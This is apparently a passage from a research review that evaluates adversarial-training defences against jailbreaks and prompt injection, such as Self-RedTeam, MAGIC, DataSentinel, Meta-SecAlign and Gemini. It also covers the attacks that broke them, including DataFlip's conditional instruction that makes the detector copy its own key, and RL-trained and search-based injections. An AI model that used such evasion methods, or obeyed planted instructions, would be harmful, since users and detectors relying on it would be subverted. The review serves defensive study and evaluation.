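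In three of the tests, outside attackers optimised against the finished defender. PAIR uses a language model that rewrites a prompt based on the target's answer. AutoDAN generates variants of a prompt and keeps the most successful. X-Teaming plans a conversation of several turns. All three are generic methods, and the defender's gains against them averaged 31% over three sizes of Qwen model. X-Teaming used only 50 harmful requests, so the fall in its success rate from 88% to 80% amounts to four requests. Liu and colleagues report no tests by human red-teamers or by an attacker trained specifically against the finished model.

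### How much the moving attacker contributes

To test whether co-training caused the gains, Liu and colleagues also trained models in only one role. The defender-only model learned from a fixed set of prompts. It quickly reached almost perfect harmlessness in training and was better than the self-play model at refusing when it should. On WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, however, the 14B version gave harmful answers 51% of the time, compared with 27% for self-play. These figures are for models without the extra fine-tuning; with it, the rates were 51% and 37%. The team attributes the difference to the defender-only model overfitting to static attacks.

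Overfitting is a reasonable description, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an attacker that keeps learning. The description of the training data suggests that the defender-only model practised on plain requests, since only runs with an attacker included a way to rewrite them. If so, self-play added both disguised prompts and an attacker that adapted. The advantage was also uneven. For the 7B model, with the extra fine-tuning in both cases, self-play lowered the rate on WildJailbreak from 57% to 49% but barely changed it on the replayed HarmBench attacks (16% in both cases) or on DAN (21% and 22%).

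An experiment by Wen and colleagues comes closer to separating the two effects. Their system, MAGIC, trains an attacker and a defender as separate models. In one variant, they froze the attacker after its initial training, so the defender still trained on disguised prompts but the attacker no longer adapted. The 7B defender from this variant gave harmful answers to 13% of WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, compared with 20% for the full method. But it answered only 81% of the harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 95% for the full method.

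Another MAGIC variant trained on plain harmful requests, with no attacker. Its attack success rate was also 13%, but it answered only half of the benign prompts that look like attacks. In these experiments, the adaptive attacker mainly helped the defender tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and judging the models by attack success rate alone would have favoured the wrong ones.

### An outside test of the released models

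Wen and colleagues, who developed MAGIC, also ran the most informative outside test of Self-RedTeam, using the 7B and 14B Qwen models that Liu's team had released. They ran five automated attacks on each trained defender, starting from 320 plain requests from HarmBench, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the share of requests for which each attack succeeded.

| Attack | Original 7B | Self-RedTeam 7B | MAGIC 7B | Original 14B | Self-RedTeam 14B | MAGIC 14B |
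|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 19% | 13% | 18% | 11% | 6% |
| GCG | 44% | 23% | 11% | 45% | 36% | 23% |
| PAIR | 44% | 32% | 25% | 32% | 25% | 22% |
| TAP | 64% | 40% | 36% | 50% | 40% | 31% |
| AutoDAN | 48% | 30% | 24% | 42% | 27% | 18% |
| AutoDAN-turbo | 75% | 67% | 55% | 79% | 57% | 30% |

Self-RedTeam helped against every attack, including several very unlike what its own attacker does, which is evidence of transfer. But the attacks were run on a small scale. GCG ran for 50 steps with 128 candidates each, 2.5% of its usual number of queries. PAIR and TAP, a related method that searches a tree of rewrites, ran for three iterations, and the model writing their attacks had only seven billion parameters.

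The exception is AutoDAN-turbo, which ran for longer. It summarises the strategies it discovers and reuses them on later requests, so it is the closest of the five to an attacker newly optimised against the finished defender. It broke the 7B Self-RedTeam model on two thirds of the requests, only eight percentage points below its success rate against the original model.

Even those eight points may be noise. Wen and colleagues also tested the original 7B and 14B models with a filter that blocks answers the model itself judges harmful. With the filter, AutoDAN-turbo's success rate rose from 75% to 89% on the 7B model and from 79% to 92% on the 14B model. A filter that only blocks answers shouldn't normally help an attacker, so results for this attack probably vary a good deal from run to run. The 14B Self-RedTeam model's 22-point improvement is less likely to be noise.

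### A separate attacker and defender

Wen and colleagues used separate attacker and defender models in MAGIC because they expected the opposing goals to conflict inside a shared model. An ordinary safety-trained Llama model often refused to rewrite harmful requests, so they first fine-tuned the attacker on examples of 20 rewriting strategies, with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then trained the two models in turns, freezing one while the other learned and switching every 15 steps.

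MAGIC did better than Self-RedTeam in every cell of the table above. Its lead was larger on stored benchmarks (20% against Self-RedTeam's 44% on WildJailbreak at 7B), but the judge there was Qwen3Guard, which was also used to train MAGIC. The GPT-4o results are fairer, though they don't show that separating the roles caused the improvement, because MAGIC also changed the judge, the learning algorithm and the attacker's preparation.

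As in Go, the MAGIC defender did far better against its own attacker than against an outside one. On 600 WildJailbreak requests, MAGIC's trained attacker succeeded 58% of the time against the original 7B model and 9% against the MAGIC defender. An untrained attacker did slightly better against that defender, succeeding 10.5% of the time. On the HarmBench requests, AutoDAN-turbo succeeded 55% of the time against a 7B MAGIC defender. The attackers' skill alone doesn't explain the gap between 9% and 55%, because the requests differ and AutoDAN-turbo had many more attempts.

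Wen and colleagues also played attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other. The attackers improved at first, but further progress became harder, which they interpret as the game approaching equilibrium. An attacker stuck on mediocre strategies would produce much the same pattern, and AutoDAN-turbo's success suggests that better attacks were available.

### Shared weights and cross-play

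La Malfa and colleagues argue that sharing weights weakens the contest itself. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the one model that plays both roles. Leaving out the extra reward terms, the combined update follows

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\left(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)\right)\right]$$

When the payoff $r$ is positive, the left-hand gradient makes answer $y$ more likely and the right-hand gradient makes attack $x$ less likely. After a successful jailbreak, $r$ is negative, so the update makes the attack more likely and the answer it obtained less likely. Both gradients change the same weights. La Malfa's team expects these changes to conflict, so that the model drifts towards attacks it can already handle and a compromise that serves neither role well. They call this self-consistency.

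The argument shows that interference is possible, but not how strong it is. To first order, a step that improves the defender changes the attacker's objective in proportion to the inner product of the two gradients, which could be close to zero. La Malfa's team also simplifies the derivation by leaving out the instructions that tell the model which role to play. Those instructions allow one network to behave differently in the two roles, so leaving them out could make the conflict look worse than it is.

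Their alternative, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), freezes the original model and trains a separate adapter for each role. An adapter is a small set of additional weights, here about 1% to 3% of the model's size. On stored benchmarks, ABS clearly beat Self-RedTeam at 3B parameters, with 72% against 89% on WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts. Results were mixed at 7B, and at 14B Self-RedTeam did better on most measures of harmful behaviour. If sharing weights seriously weakened training, we might expect the disadvantage to persist in larger models, unless those models have enough capacity to keep the roles apart.

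La Malfa and colleagues then ran a cross-play test, in which attackers from one method faced defenders of the same size from the other. Each attacker rewrote 100 harmful requests, and GPT-5.4 judged the answers. Self-RedTeam's attackers succeeded on 6% of requests against ABS defenders at both 3B and 7B, while ABS attackers succeeded against Self-RedTeam's defenders on 17% at 3B and 18% at 7B. Self-RedTeam's defenders therefore faced a trained attacker from outside their own run, but that attacker had learned against a different defender and had no chance to revise its attacks.

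The team concludes that Self-RedTeam's defenders are markedly more permissive, but most of the difference could come from the attackers. Against an original Qwen model with neither kind of training, ABS attackers succeeded 35% of the time at 3B and 24% at 7B, while Self-RedTeam's attackers succeeded 18% and 9% of the time. ABS attackers were therefore two to three times as successful against the same defender, which is close to their lead of about threefold in cross-play. The results are much stronger evidence that sharing weights produced weaker attackers than that it produced weaker defenders.

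### Attackers that lose their variety

A defender learns most from an attacker that keeps finding different kinds of attack. Liu and colleagues found that training the two together made the attacks more varied. When they trained an attacker against a fixed defender, it fell into mode collapse, and 86% of its attacks used one tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks, and the attacks were 17.8% more diverse by a measure of how similar their meanings are. The collapsed attacker is a fairly weak baseline for this comparison.

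A Microsoft study, *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), had less success. The team trained the attacker and defender as separate models with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They first trained the attacker alone against GPT-4.1, so that the defender would not dominate from the start. They then trained 7B and 14B Qwen2.5 attackers in alternation with a 7B Qwen2.5 defender. These attackers could see the defender's replies and adapt over several turns, which Self-RedTeam's attacker could not do.

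The method produced effective attackers that also worked on models absent from training. Removing a model's refusals did not automatically make it a good attacker, so the trained attackers had learned something from their targets. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the attacker's diversity tended to collapse as GRPO training went on, and two recent techniques for preventing this didn't solve the problem. OpenAI had the same problem in early versions of GPT-Red, which trained against a single defender, and later trained its attacker against many.

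GRPO does not seem to eliminate variety altogether. MAGIC also uses it, and Wen and colleagues report that their attacker learned to combine strategies in ways absent from its initial examples, such as role-play with translation. Starting with 20 strategies may have helped, and overall diversity could still have declined despite a few new combinations.

Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that if the attacker's range of attacks narrows, the defender may be less robust to unfamiliar ones. They measure their defenders' safety with benchmarks that include HarmBench, WildJailbreak and DAN. These consist of stored prompts, so they are a weak test of robustness to unfamiliar attacks.

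## DataSentinel: an injection detector trained by a minimax game, then broken

DataSentinel is a separate model that checks documents for prompt injections before the main model reads them, whereas the models in the previous section had to resist hostile prompts themselves. Yupei Liu, Yuqi Jia and colleagues (*DataSentinel*, 2025) trained it against injections optimised to escape detection, and it then missed almost none of the attacks they tried. Within months, other researchers had written attacks that it usually missed.

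### A detector that is meant to be distracted

DataSentinel builds on known-answer detection, which relies on a language model's tendency to follow planted instructions. The system tells a detector model to repeat a random key, such as seven letters, and to ignore the document that follows. If the document is clean, the detector repeats the key. If it contains an injection, the detector may follow that instead and leave the key out of its answer, and the system then flags the document.

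In an earlier benchmark, *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023), the untrained version of this method was the best existing detector. But it missed injections that didn't override its instruction to repeat the key, and such injections can still work on the main model. DataSentinel therefore fine-tuned the detector, a version of the open model Mistral-7B, so that injections would more easily stop it from repeating the key.

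Let $g$ be the detector, $d_k$ the instruction to repeat key $k$, and $x$ a clean document. The attacker adds a planted task $e$ with some text $z$, the separator, in front of it. Writing $\|$ for joining pieces of text, the objective in simplified form is

$$\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{z}\Pr\big(k\in g(d_k\,\|\,x\,\|\,z\,\|\,e)\big)+\Pr\big(k\notin g(d_k\,\|\,x)\big)\right]$$

The first term is the probability of a miss, where the detector repeats the key despite an injection. The second is the probability of a false alarm, where it fails to repeat the key for a clean document. The formula leaves out the requirement that the attack also get the main model to carry out the planted task.

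Training alternates between the attacker and the detector. The inner attacker uses gradients to adjust only a short separator, not the planted task, so that the detector repeats the key. The detector then trains on the resulting attacks, which are optimised against its current weights. This isn't self-play in the strict sense, because the attacker is a search procedure rather than a second model that learns.

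According to Nasr and colleagues, the original DataSentinel paper reported near-zero miss rates against handwritten attacks tailored to the defence and against the gradient method GCG.

### An injection that returns the key

Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, noticed that an attacker doesn't need to know the secret key. The attacker can't guess it, since there are about eight billion seven-letter strings, but the detector reads the key and the attacker's text together, so the attacker can ask the detector to copy the key.

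The DataFlip attack is an instruction to repeat a key if the model has been asked to, and otherwise to carry out the planted task. The detector has been asked to repeat a key, so it returns the key and passes the document as clean. The main model has not been asked to, so it carries out the planted task. DataFlip needs no optimisation or access to model weights, but the attacker must know roughly how the detection instruction is worded, which DataSentinel's own threat model also allows.

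The team splits the probability of a miss into two parts:

$$\Pr(\text{miss})=\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2\cdot I$$

Here $\epsilon_1$ is the chance that the detector follows its own instruction despite the injection, and $\epsilon_2$ is the chance that it follows the injection. $I$ is 1 if following the injection produces the key and 0 otherwise. For an ordinary injection $I$ is 0, so training can remove nearly all misses by making the detector follow the injection. DataFlip sets $I$ to 1, so following the injection causes a miss. A detector that always followed one instruction or the other would have $\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2=1$ and would miss every such attack.

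An experiment by Choudhary and colleagues supports this account. They gave the trained detector 500 different keys and a planted instruction to return the key followed by a particular word. The detector's own instruction didn't ask for that word, so its appearance in the output indicates that the detector was following the injection. The detector returned both the key and the word 94.8% of the time.

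They then ran the complete attack with seven planted tasks and 600 contaminated documents per task. The table shows how often the trained detector and the original Mistral-7B missed DataFlip. The last column gives the attacker's score on the planted task across four main models (GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek R1), with attacks that the trained detector caught scored as zero.

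| Planted task | Missed by original model | Missed by trained detector | Attacker's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech detection | 10.0% | 98.7% | 45.0–64.5% |
| Grammar correction | 4.5% | 97.5% | 14.3–50.3% |
| Spam detection | 4.8% | 95.0% | 50.3–84.3% |
| Sentiment analysis | 10.5% | 93.7% | 52.7–88.8% |
| Duplicate-sentence detection | 11.7% | 88.2% | 38.3–58.2% |
| Natural-language inference | 8.5% | 87.3% | 53.0–74.2% |
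| Summarisation | 7.0% | 46.5% | 8.9–14.4% |

The scores partly depend on how hard each task is, so it is more useful to compare them with the same attack's scores without a detector. On Claude 4 Sonnet, the detector lowered the attacker's score only from 93.8% to 88.8% for sentiment analysis, and from 35.8% to 14.4% for summarisation.

Summarisation is also the task the detector was trained on. That training may have made it so likely to follow planted summarisation requests that it often ignored the condition and summarised the text immediately, which would have triggered the alarm. Choudhary and colleagues don't test this explanation, but the difference suggests that what the detector learned was partly specific to its training task.

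They also conclude that DataSentinel's training made the detector less robust, because the original model missed far fewer DataFlip attacks. That comparison is weak because the original model also flagged between 79% and 100% of clean documents, and a detector that flags nearly everything will miss very little. The trained detector flagged at most 1% of clean documents, and it caught every example of an older handwritten attack that the original model sometimes missed. So training turned a useless detector into one that worked on familiar attacks. Showing that it also increased the weakness DataFlip exploits would require comparing the two models at similar false-alarm rates, or at least checking how often the original model copies the key when told to.

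DataFlip's attack document contained no innocent text, which makes the attack stronger but also easier for a person to notice. On a web page, an attacker could do this only by controlling the whole page, not by adding a single comment.

### An injection that redefines the task

Nasr and colleagues attacked DataSentinel with a language model trained by reinforcement learning. This attacker proposed text to place in front of the data and was rewarded when the text worked. The team used two tasks from DataSentinel's evaluation, sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative) and spam detection. The main model was told to do one, and the attacker had to make it do the other without triggering the detector.

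The attack got past the detector in every case, and the main model reached over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task in both directions, comparable to an undefended model. This accuracy measures how often the hijacked model answered the attacker's task correctly. It is not an attack success rate, so it can't be compared directly with the miss rates above.

The example attack that Nasr's team published describes the job as spam classification and makes the sentiment of the text a clue to whether it is spam. It doesn't tell the model to abandon the user's task. Nasr and colleagues point out that it redefines some terms but leaves the structure of the output unchanged, which could make such an attack very hard to detect.

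This attack also seems to exploit a different failure from DataFlip. The published text doesn't mention a key or ask for anything to be repeated, so the detector could hardly have produced the key by following it. More likely, the detector ignored the planted text and followed its own instruction. That would be an $\epsilon_1$ miss, the kind training was supposed to remove. One example can't establish how all the successful attacks worked, but it suggests that DataSentinel had learned to be distracted only by planted instructions resembling the ones it had seen.

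### Attacks written by coding assistants

*Locks Tested Without Burglars* (2025) examines how much expertise such attacks require. The researchers had coding assistants such as Claude Code read the source code of DataSentinel, MELON and DRIFT. The assistants extracted hidden prompts and assumptions from the code and wrote attacks in ordinary language to get around the three defences. Attack success rates rose by up to 50–60%.

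This figure is a maximum over three defences and several benchmarks, so it is weak evidence of how badly DataSentinel did. The study matters more because a commercially available assistant did much of the analysis, whereas Choudhary's team analysed the method themselves and Nasr's team trained an attacker. If a defence's code is public, its developers should probably assume that attackers know the wording of its detection instruction.

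DataSentinel's developers do not appear to have published a reply or a revised detector. An undated copy of the instructions for their code, *Open-Prompt-Injection*, offers the trained detector for download and mentions none of these attacks, but this is weak evidence because the copy may predate some of them.

### Whether more training could repair it

The inner attacker's search was clearly too weak. Adjusting a short separator with gradients is unlikely to produce a coherent conditional instruction or a new description of the task. Yet both successful attacks consist of text placed where the separator goes, in front of the data or the planted task. If $z$ could be text of any length, the inner maximum would include DataFlip, and a detector that minimised the whole expression would have to flag it. The objective therefore covered these attacks, but the gradient search used to approximate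 the maximum did not find them.

Choudhary and colleagues say that DataFlip's conditional structure is similar to that of handwritten attacks in the DataSentinel paper. The detector reportedly missed almost none of those attacks, but it missed DataFlip most of the time. The developers had tested only a few versions of the idea, so their results were poor evidence that the idea itself didn't work.

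Choudhary and colleagues doubt that a stronger inner attacker would be enough to fix this. They accept that training on particular conditional attacks could teach the detector to resist those attacks, but the same request can be worded in practically unlimited ways. The detector would also be learning conflicting lessons, because it should follow planted instructions so that the alarm works, except when following them would return the key.

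The second objection is specific to this method. It identifies a real difficulty but doesn't show that training must fail. The system checks only whether the key is present in the detector's output, so a detector could learn to omit the key whenever a document contains an instruction, without following the instruction. The key would then just mean "clean", and DataSentinel would have become an ordinary classifier. Choudhary's team recommends dropping the requirement that the detector follow injections. But they did not retrain DataSentinel on conditional attacks and attack it again, so they haven't tested the claim that more training couldn't repair it. A useful experiment would put a language model that writes whole injections into the training loop, then test the finished detector against a new attacker.

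Other repairs also look limited. Developers could hide the detection instruction, but Choudhary and colleagues argue that an attacker can still write a condition that distinguishes a request with a fixed answer from an ordinary task. That seems plausible, though their experiments all used the instruction's known wording. Developers could also run the detector on every part of a document separately, to try to isolate the planted task from the condition around it. But a document of 100 sentences has 5,050 unbroken runs of sentences, so the computation needed grows quickly with length, and an attacker could still reword the planted task so that it escapes detection even when checked alone.

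Replacing the method with an ordinary classifier would remove the weakness DataFlip exploits, but Nasr's team also got past several such classifiers. Choudhary and colleagues suggest examining how the detector reaches its answer, for example which parts of the input it attends to. A related approach reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Rahman and Alouani (2026), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection Detectors through Evasive Injections*, found that detectors based on activations were highly vulnerable to injections optimised to evade them.

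## The 2025 studies that re-attacked published defences

The reinforcement-learning attack on DataSentinel comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, in which Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. In May 2025, a Google DeepMind team had described how it trained Gemini on automated attacks and then attacked it again. Neither study tested a model trained by self-play. Both tested simpler methods, mostly ones in which a model learns from attacks prepared beforehand, so their results show what self-play would have to improve on.

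### Four steps and four kinds of attacker

Nasr's team describes every attack as a four-step loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores it by how the defended system responds, selects the most promising attempts, and updates its approach. This loop can use gradients, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search or people.

The team used gradients least. They ran GCG only against RPO, a defence that adds specially optimised text to the prompt.

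In the reinforcement-learning version, the attacker is a language model without safety training. It sends the defended system an attack, sees the response and a score, reflects on both, and tries again. Each session lasts five rounds and is scored by its best attempt. The team ran 32 sessions for each example and used the results to update the attacker's weights with GRPO. They also gave the attacker the methods section of the paper describing the defence. In He's terms, the attack is therefore both defense-adaptive and iterative-adaptive.

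The evolutionary search improves a pool of attack texts without changing the attacker's weights. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a selection of earlier attempts and writes eight new ones at a time. A separate critic model grades each attempt from 1 to 10, because a record of success or failure wouldn't show which failures came close. The program keeps the best attempt for each combination of length and diversity, so one successful style can't replace all the others. It can query the target up to 800 times per scenario.

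The search and the human contest both used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out a user's task with simulated tools such as email and a calendar. Each scenario pairs a user's task with an attacker's task, and one tool's output contains an injection. The search ran on 80 of these pairs, and an attack counted as successful if the agent completed the attacker's task, whether or not it also completed the user's.

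### Results for each kind of defence

The twelve defences fall into four groups. Prompting defences change the text around the untrusted data. For example, Spotlighting marks the data with control tokens, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. Training defences change the model. Filters are separate classifiers that look for attacks. The fourth group, DataSentinel and MELON, relies on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know, such as a secret key.

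The table covers the eight defences the team tested on AgentDojo. "Fixed attack" is the benchmark's standard injection template, run for comparison. The first three columns of figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the Meta-SecAlign row, where the defence is itself a model. The median includes only scenarios where the search succeeded.

| Defence | Group | Fixed attack | Search | Median queries | Search on GPT-5 Mini |
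|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | Training | 5% | 96% | 37 | – |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
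| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |

The results of the fixed attack barely predicted those of the search. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, yet the search broke undefended GPT-5 Mini in three quarters of the scenarios. Nasr and colleagues think a larger budget would raise that figure.

PIGuard did best of the filters, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. Combining defences helped somewhat. Adding PIGuard to Meta-SecAlign lowered the attack success rate from 96% to 64%, again with a large loss of usefulness.

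### Models trained on fixed examples

The three training defences, StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and Circuit Breakers, are the closest of the twelve to adversarially trained models. StruQ marks off a data section with reserved tokens and trains the model to follow only instructions outside it. The training set mixes clean examples with examples that have an instruction planted in the data. A filter removes the reserved tokens from incoming text so that an attacker can't fake the boundary. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) reports that known handwritten attacks almost never work on StruQ, but GCG succeeds about 60% of the time.

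Nasr's reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded against StruQ in every case it was tried on. Most of its attacks imitated a system message. StruQ's filter can stop an attacker from forging the boundary between instructions and data, but it doesn't stop ordinary text in the data section from sounding authoritative.

The attacker here only had to make the model produce a particular term, which is much easier than making an agent send an email. In one setting the attacker could also choose the term, and it learned to repeat a string many times because language models tend to echo repeated text. The team called this reward hacking, since it raised the attacker's score without showing anything useful about StruQ.

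Meta-SecAlign is a harder target. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) built each of its training examples by taking an instruction and its data from a general instruction dataset, planting an unrelated instruction in the data, and generating one answer to each instruction. Training raises the probability of the answer to the real instruction relative to the answer to the planted one. In 90% of examples, the planted instruction simply sits at the start or end of the data. In the other 10%, it follows a fake reply, as if a new turn had begun. Training involves no search for injections that work on the current model.

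AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 1.9% against the 70B version. Nasr's team measured attack success rates of 5% with the fixed template and 96% with the search.

Even the low static figures depend on the test setup. *Heads of Security* (2026) examines Meta-SecAlign-70B on InjecAgent, another benchmark of injections in tool outputs. In the developers' own test, attacks succeeded in 0.5% of cases, but that test puts the agent's tool definitions in the untrusted part of the input, which makes it harder for the model to use any tool. With the definitions in the trusted part, and a different scoring rule and set of cases, the rate was 5%. The undefended Llama model's rate in that second test was only 16%, which left little room for any defence to show an improvement.

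Meta-SecAlign's development also shows that a model trained on fixed attacks can learn too narrow a rule. Its predecessor, SecAlign, always placed the planted instruction at the end of the data in training. Chen and colleagues found that a model trained this way learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, that was often the user's request, and the 70B model sometimes gave an empty response. It completed 15.5% of tasks. Moving half of the injections to the start of the data in training raised this to 84.5%.

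The first model had learned to recognise a habit of its training attacker instead of learning to distinguish instructions from data. Its attack success rate on AgentDojo was 0%, so a test that didn't measure usefulness would have ranked it above its replacement.

Circuit Breakers defends against jailbreaks by training a model to divert the internal activations that lead to harmful answers. Nasr's reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against this defence on 100% of the HarmBench requests.

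None of these three results tests self-play, or the optimisation of attacks during training that Nasr and colleagues credit with making image classifiers more robust. Their paper is strong evidence against relying on fixed training attacks, but it doesn't show how much a capable attacker in the training loop would help, because DataSentinel's attacker was too weak to test this.

### Attackers with access to the weights

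GCG, an attack that uses gradients to decide which tokens to try next, rarely worked on the original SecAlign. SecAlign's developers had offered this as evidence of robustness to optimised attacks, but Pandya and colleagues suspected that GCG was searching badly. They compared it on 50 examples with a search that tried random tokens, using the same number of steps and candidates, and found that the gradients made no consistent difference.

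Their own attack, ASTRA, starts with a different target. When a language model produces a token, each of its attention heads spreads a total weight of 1 over the earlier tokens. ASTRA first looks for text that moves this weight onto the attacker's instruction, by minimising

$$L=\sum_{h} w_h\left(1-\sum_{j\in J}A_h[n,j]\right)$$

Here $A_h[n,j]$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to token $j$ when the model is about to produce the next token, and $J$ is the set of positions holding the attacker's instruction. The factor $w_h$ is larger for heads that have more influence on the desired output. If the influential heads attend only to the attacker's instruction, $L$ is zero. ASTRA then runs ordinary GCG, starting from the text it has found.

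The table shows success rates against SecAlign versions of two models, by the number of tokens the attacker could optimise.

| Tokens | Llama 3 8B, GCG | Llama 3 8B, ASTRA | Mistral 7B, GCG | Mistral 7B, ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 35 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

SecAlign's developers had limited the attacker to 20 tokens in their tests. With 35, even plain GCG broke SecAlign about half the time or more, and nothing in practice limits an attacker to 20 tokens on a web page. But these tests were small, with 40 examples per condition. The attacker also knew the model's weights and the complete prompt, and only had to make the answer begin with one particular word.

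Researchers no longer have to design stronger white-box attacks by hand. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents developed attack algorithms by experimenting on older models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The best algorithms reached a 100% attack success rate on Meta-SecAlign-70B with a similar one-word goal, compared with 82% for the best existing algorithm after tuning. The agents had not designed them for prompt injection or for this model.

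### The human contest

The public competition in Nasr's study offered \$20,000 in prizes. Entrants wrote injections in a browser, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran, and revised their text. Shorter attacks earned more points, so entrants had a reason to keep working after their first success.

The contest came close to the strongest kind of test, but its entrants saw the models under false names and didn't know whether a defence was present. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers full details of the defence, which would presumably make their attacks more effective.

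The comparison between human attackers and automated search covers 29 scenarios, including some with Meta-SecAlign. People together broke all of them, and the search broke 69%. Three people attempted every scenario. The best broke 75%, and the search did better than the other two, so much of the human lead came from having many different people try. The search ran only once per scenario, and the team expects that several independent runs would have done considerably better.

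People also needed fewer queries as a group, partly because the group's result in each scenario comes from whoever succeeded soonest.

The contest gives much weaker evidence about how the defences compare with each other. For five of them, the team reports the share of submissions that succeeded with and without the defence. Spotlighting appeared to raise the rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 29% to 44%, and PromptGuard from 9% to 24%. A filter that only blocks text shouldn't make attacks easier, so these differences probably reflect who entered each challenge and how much practice they had.

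MELON did cut the rate sharply for one model, from 11.1% to 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning.

### Whether large budgets exaggerate the risk

One objection to these studies is that few real attackers would use 800 queries and a frontier model on one injection. Nasr's team answers that a defence should survive an attack that uses a few days of GPU time. That is a reasonable standard for security claims, but a company can't use it to estimate how often its agent will be hijacked.

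Query counts are a better measure of how well the defence held up. The median successful search against Meta-SecAlign took 37 queries, about 2.6 times the 14 needed against the undefended Llama model it was built from, but 37 is still few. Most searches levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, so the full budget of 800 mattered less than it seems.

The objection is stronger about access than about budget. In AgentDojo, the attacker tunes its text for a known user request and sees what the agent does after every attempt. Someone emailing a stranger's assistant usually has neither advantage. They could practise on their own copy of the product, but their text would have to work on requests they hadn't seen. The search also counts a scenario as broken after a single success, so its results don't show how reliably the same text would work again.

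*PISmith* (2026) tested transfer to new requests directly. It used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the 8B version of Meta-SecAlign on just 100 question-answering examples. On twelve other benchmarks, the attacker succeeded 87% of the time with one attempt and almost always with ten. Search methods such as PAIR and TAP averaged only 11% to 21%, so a tester who used only those methods would have thought the model fairly robust.

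### Gemini, trained on attacks and attacked again

Google DeepMind's experiment is closer to co-training, because its training attacks came from automated attackers aimed at Gemini. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, studied injections that make the model send a user's private information, such as a passport number, to an attacker. The attacker knew neither the information nor the earlier conversation, so each attack text had to work across many conversations. The team scored each text on a test set the attacker hadn't used. This is a stricter measure than Nasr's, where one success per scenario was enough.

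They used three methods to find attacks:

- TAP rewrites attacks in plain language and keeps the ones that bring the model's output closest to the desired tool call.
- Actor-critic also writes plain language, but it uses the model's estimated probability of complying as feedback.
- Beam search adds random tokens to a direct request and keeps those that raise this probability.

In every setting, at least one attack method succeeded against undefended Gemini 2.0 on more than 70% of the test conversations, and a highly successful attack cost less than \$10 to create.

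To train Gemini 2.5, the team generated varied conversations involving many tools and ran the three methods to find successful attacks. A fourth method then rewrote these attacks into many thousands more. For each successful attack, the team produced an example of good behaviour by adding an explicit warning to the prompt and keeping responses that ignored the injection and completed the user's task. They fine-tuned the model on these examples and also applied reinforcement learning. This training included the email tool, but the team held back the calendar tool for testing.

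They first replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0, using five tools absent from the training. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. They then used the attack methods to search for new attacks against Gemini 2.5. The table gives the success rate of the best text each method found.

| Method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
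|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The team reports an average reduction of about 47%, which is in percentage points and covers all six comparisons. Beam search accounts for much of it. The success rates of the two methods that write plain language fell by only 29 points on average. A real attacker would use whichever method works best, so the relevant rates are TAP's, which fell from almost 100% to 54% with email but only to 95% with the calendar. Shi and colleagues say that without the new attacks they would have wrongly concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is.

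Gemini 2.5's developers also acknowledge that they used the same attack methods, including TAP, in training and testing. Gemini 2.5 had learned to resist many of the texts that TAP wrote for an older model, but TAP still succeeded when it could search for new ones against the finished model. This is a good argument for continuing to attack the model as it trains.

The calendar result could partly reflect an unfamiliar tool, since TAP's success rate fell much further with email than with the calendar. But actor-critic's success rate fell further with the calendar, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation.

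It is also unclear how much of the change came from adversarial training. Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 differ in many other ways, and the team thinks 2.5's greater general ability probably made it easier to attack in plain language. If so, the table understates the benefit of the training.

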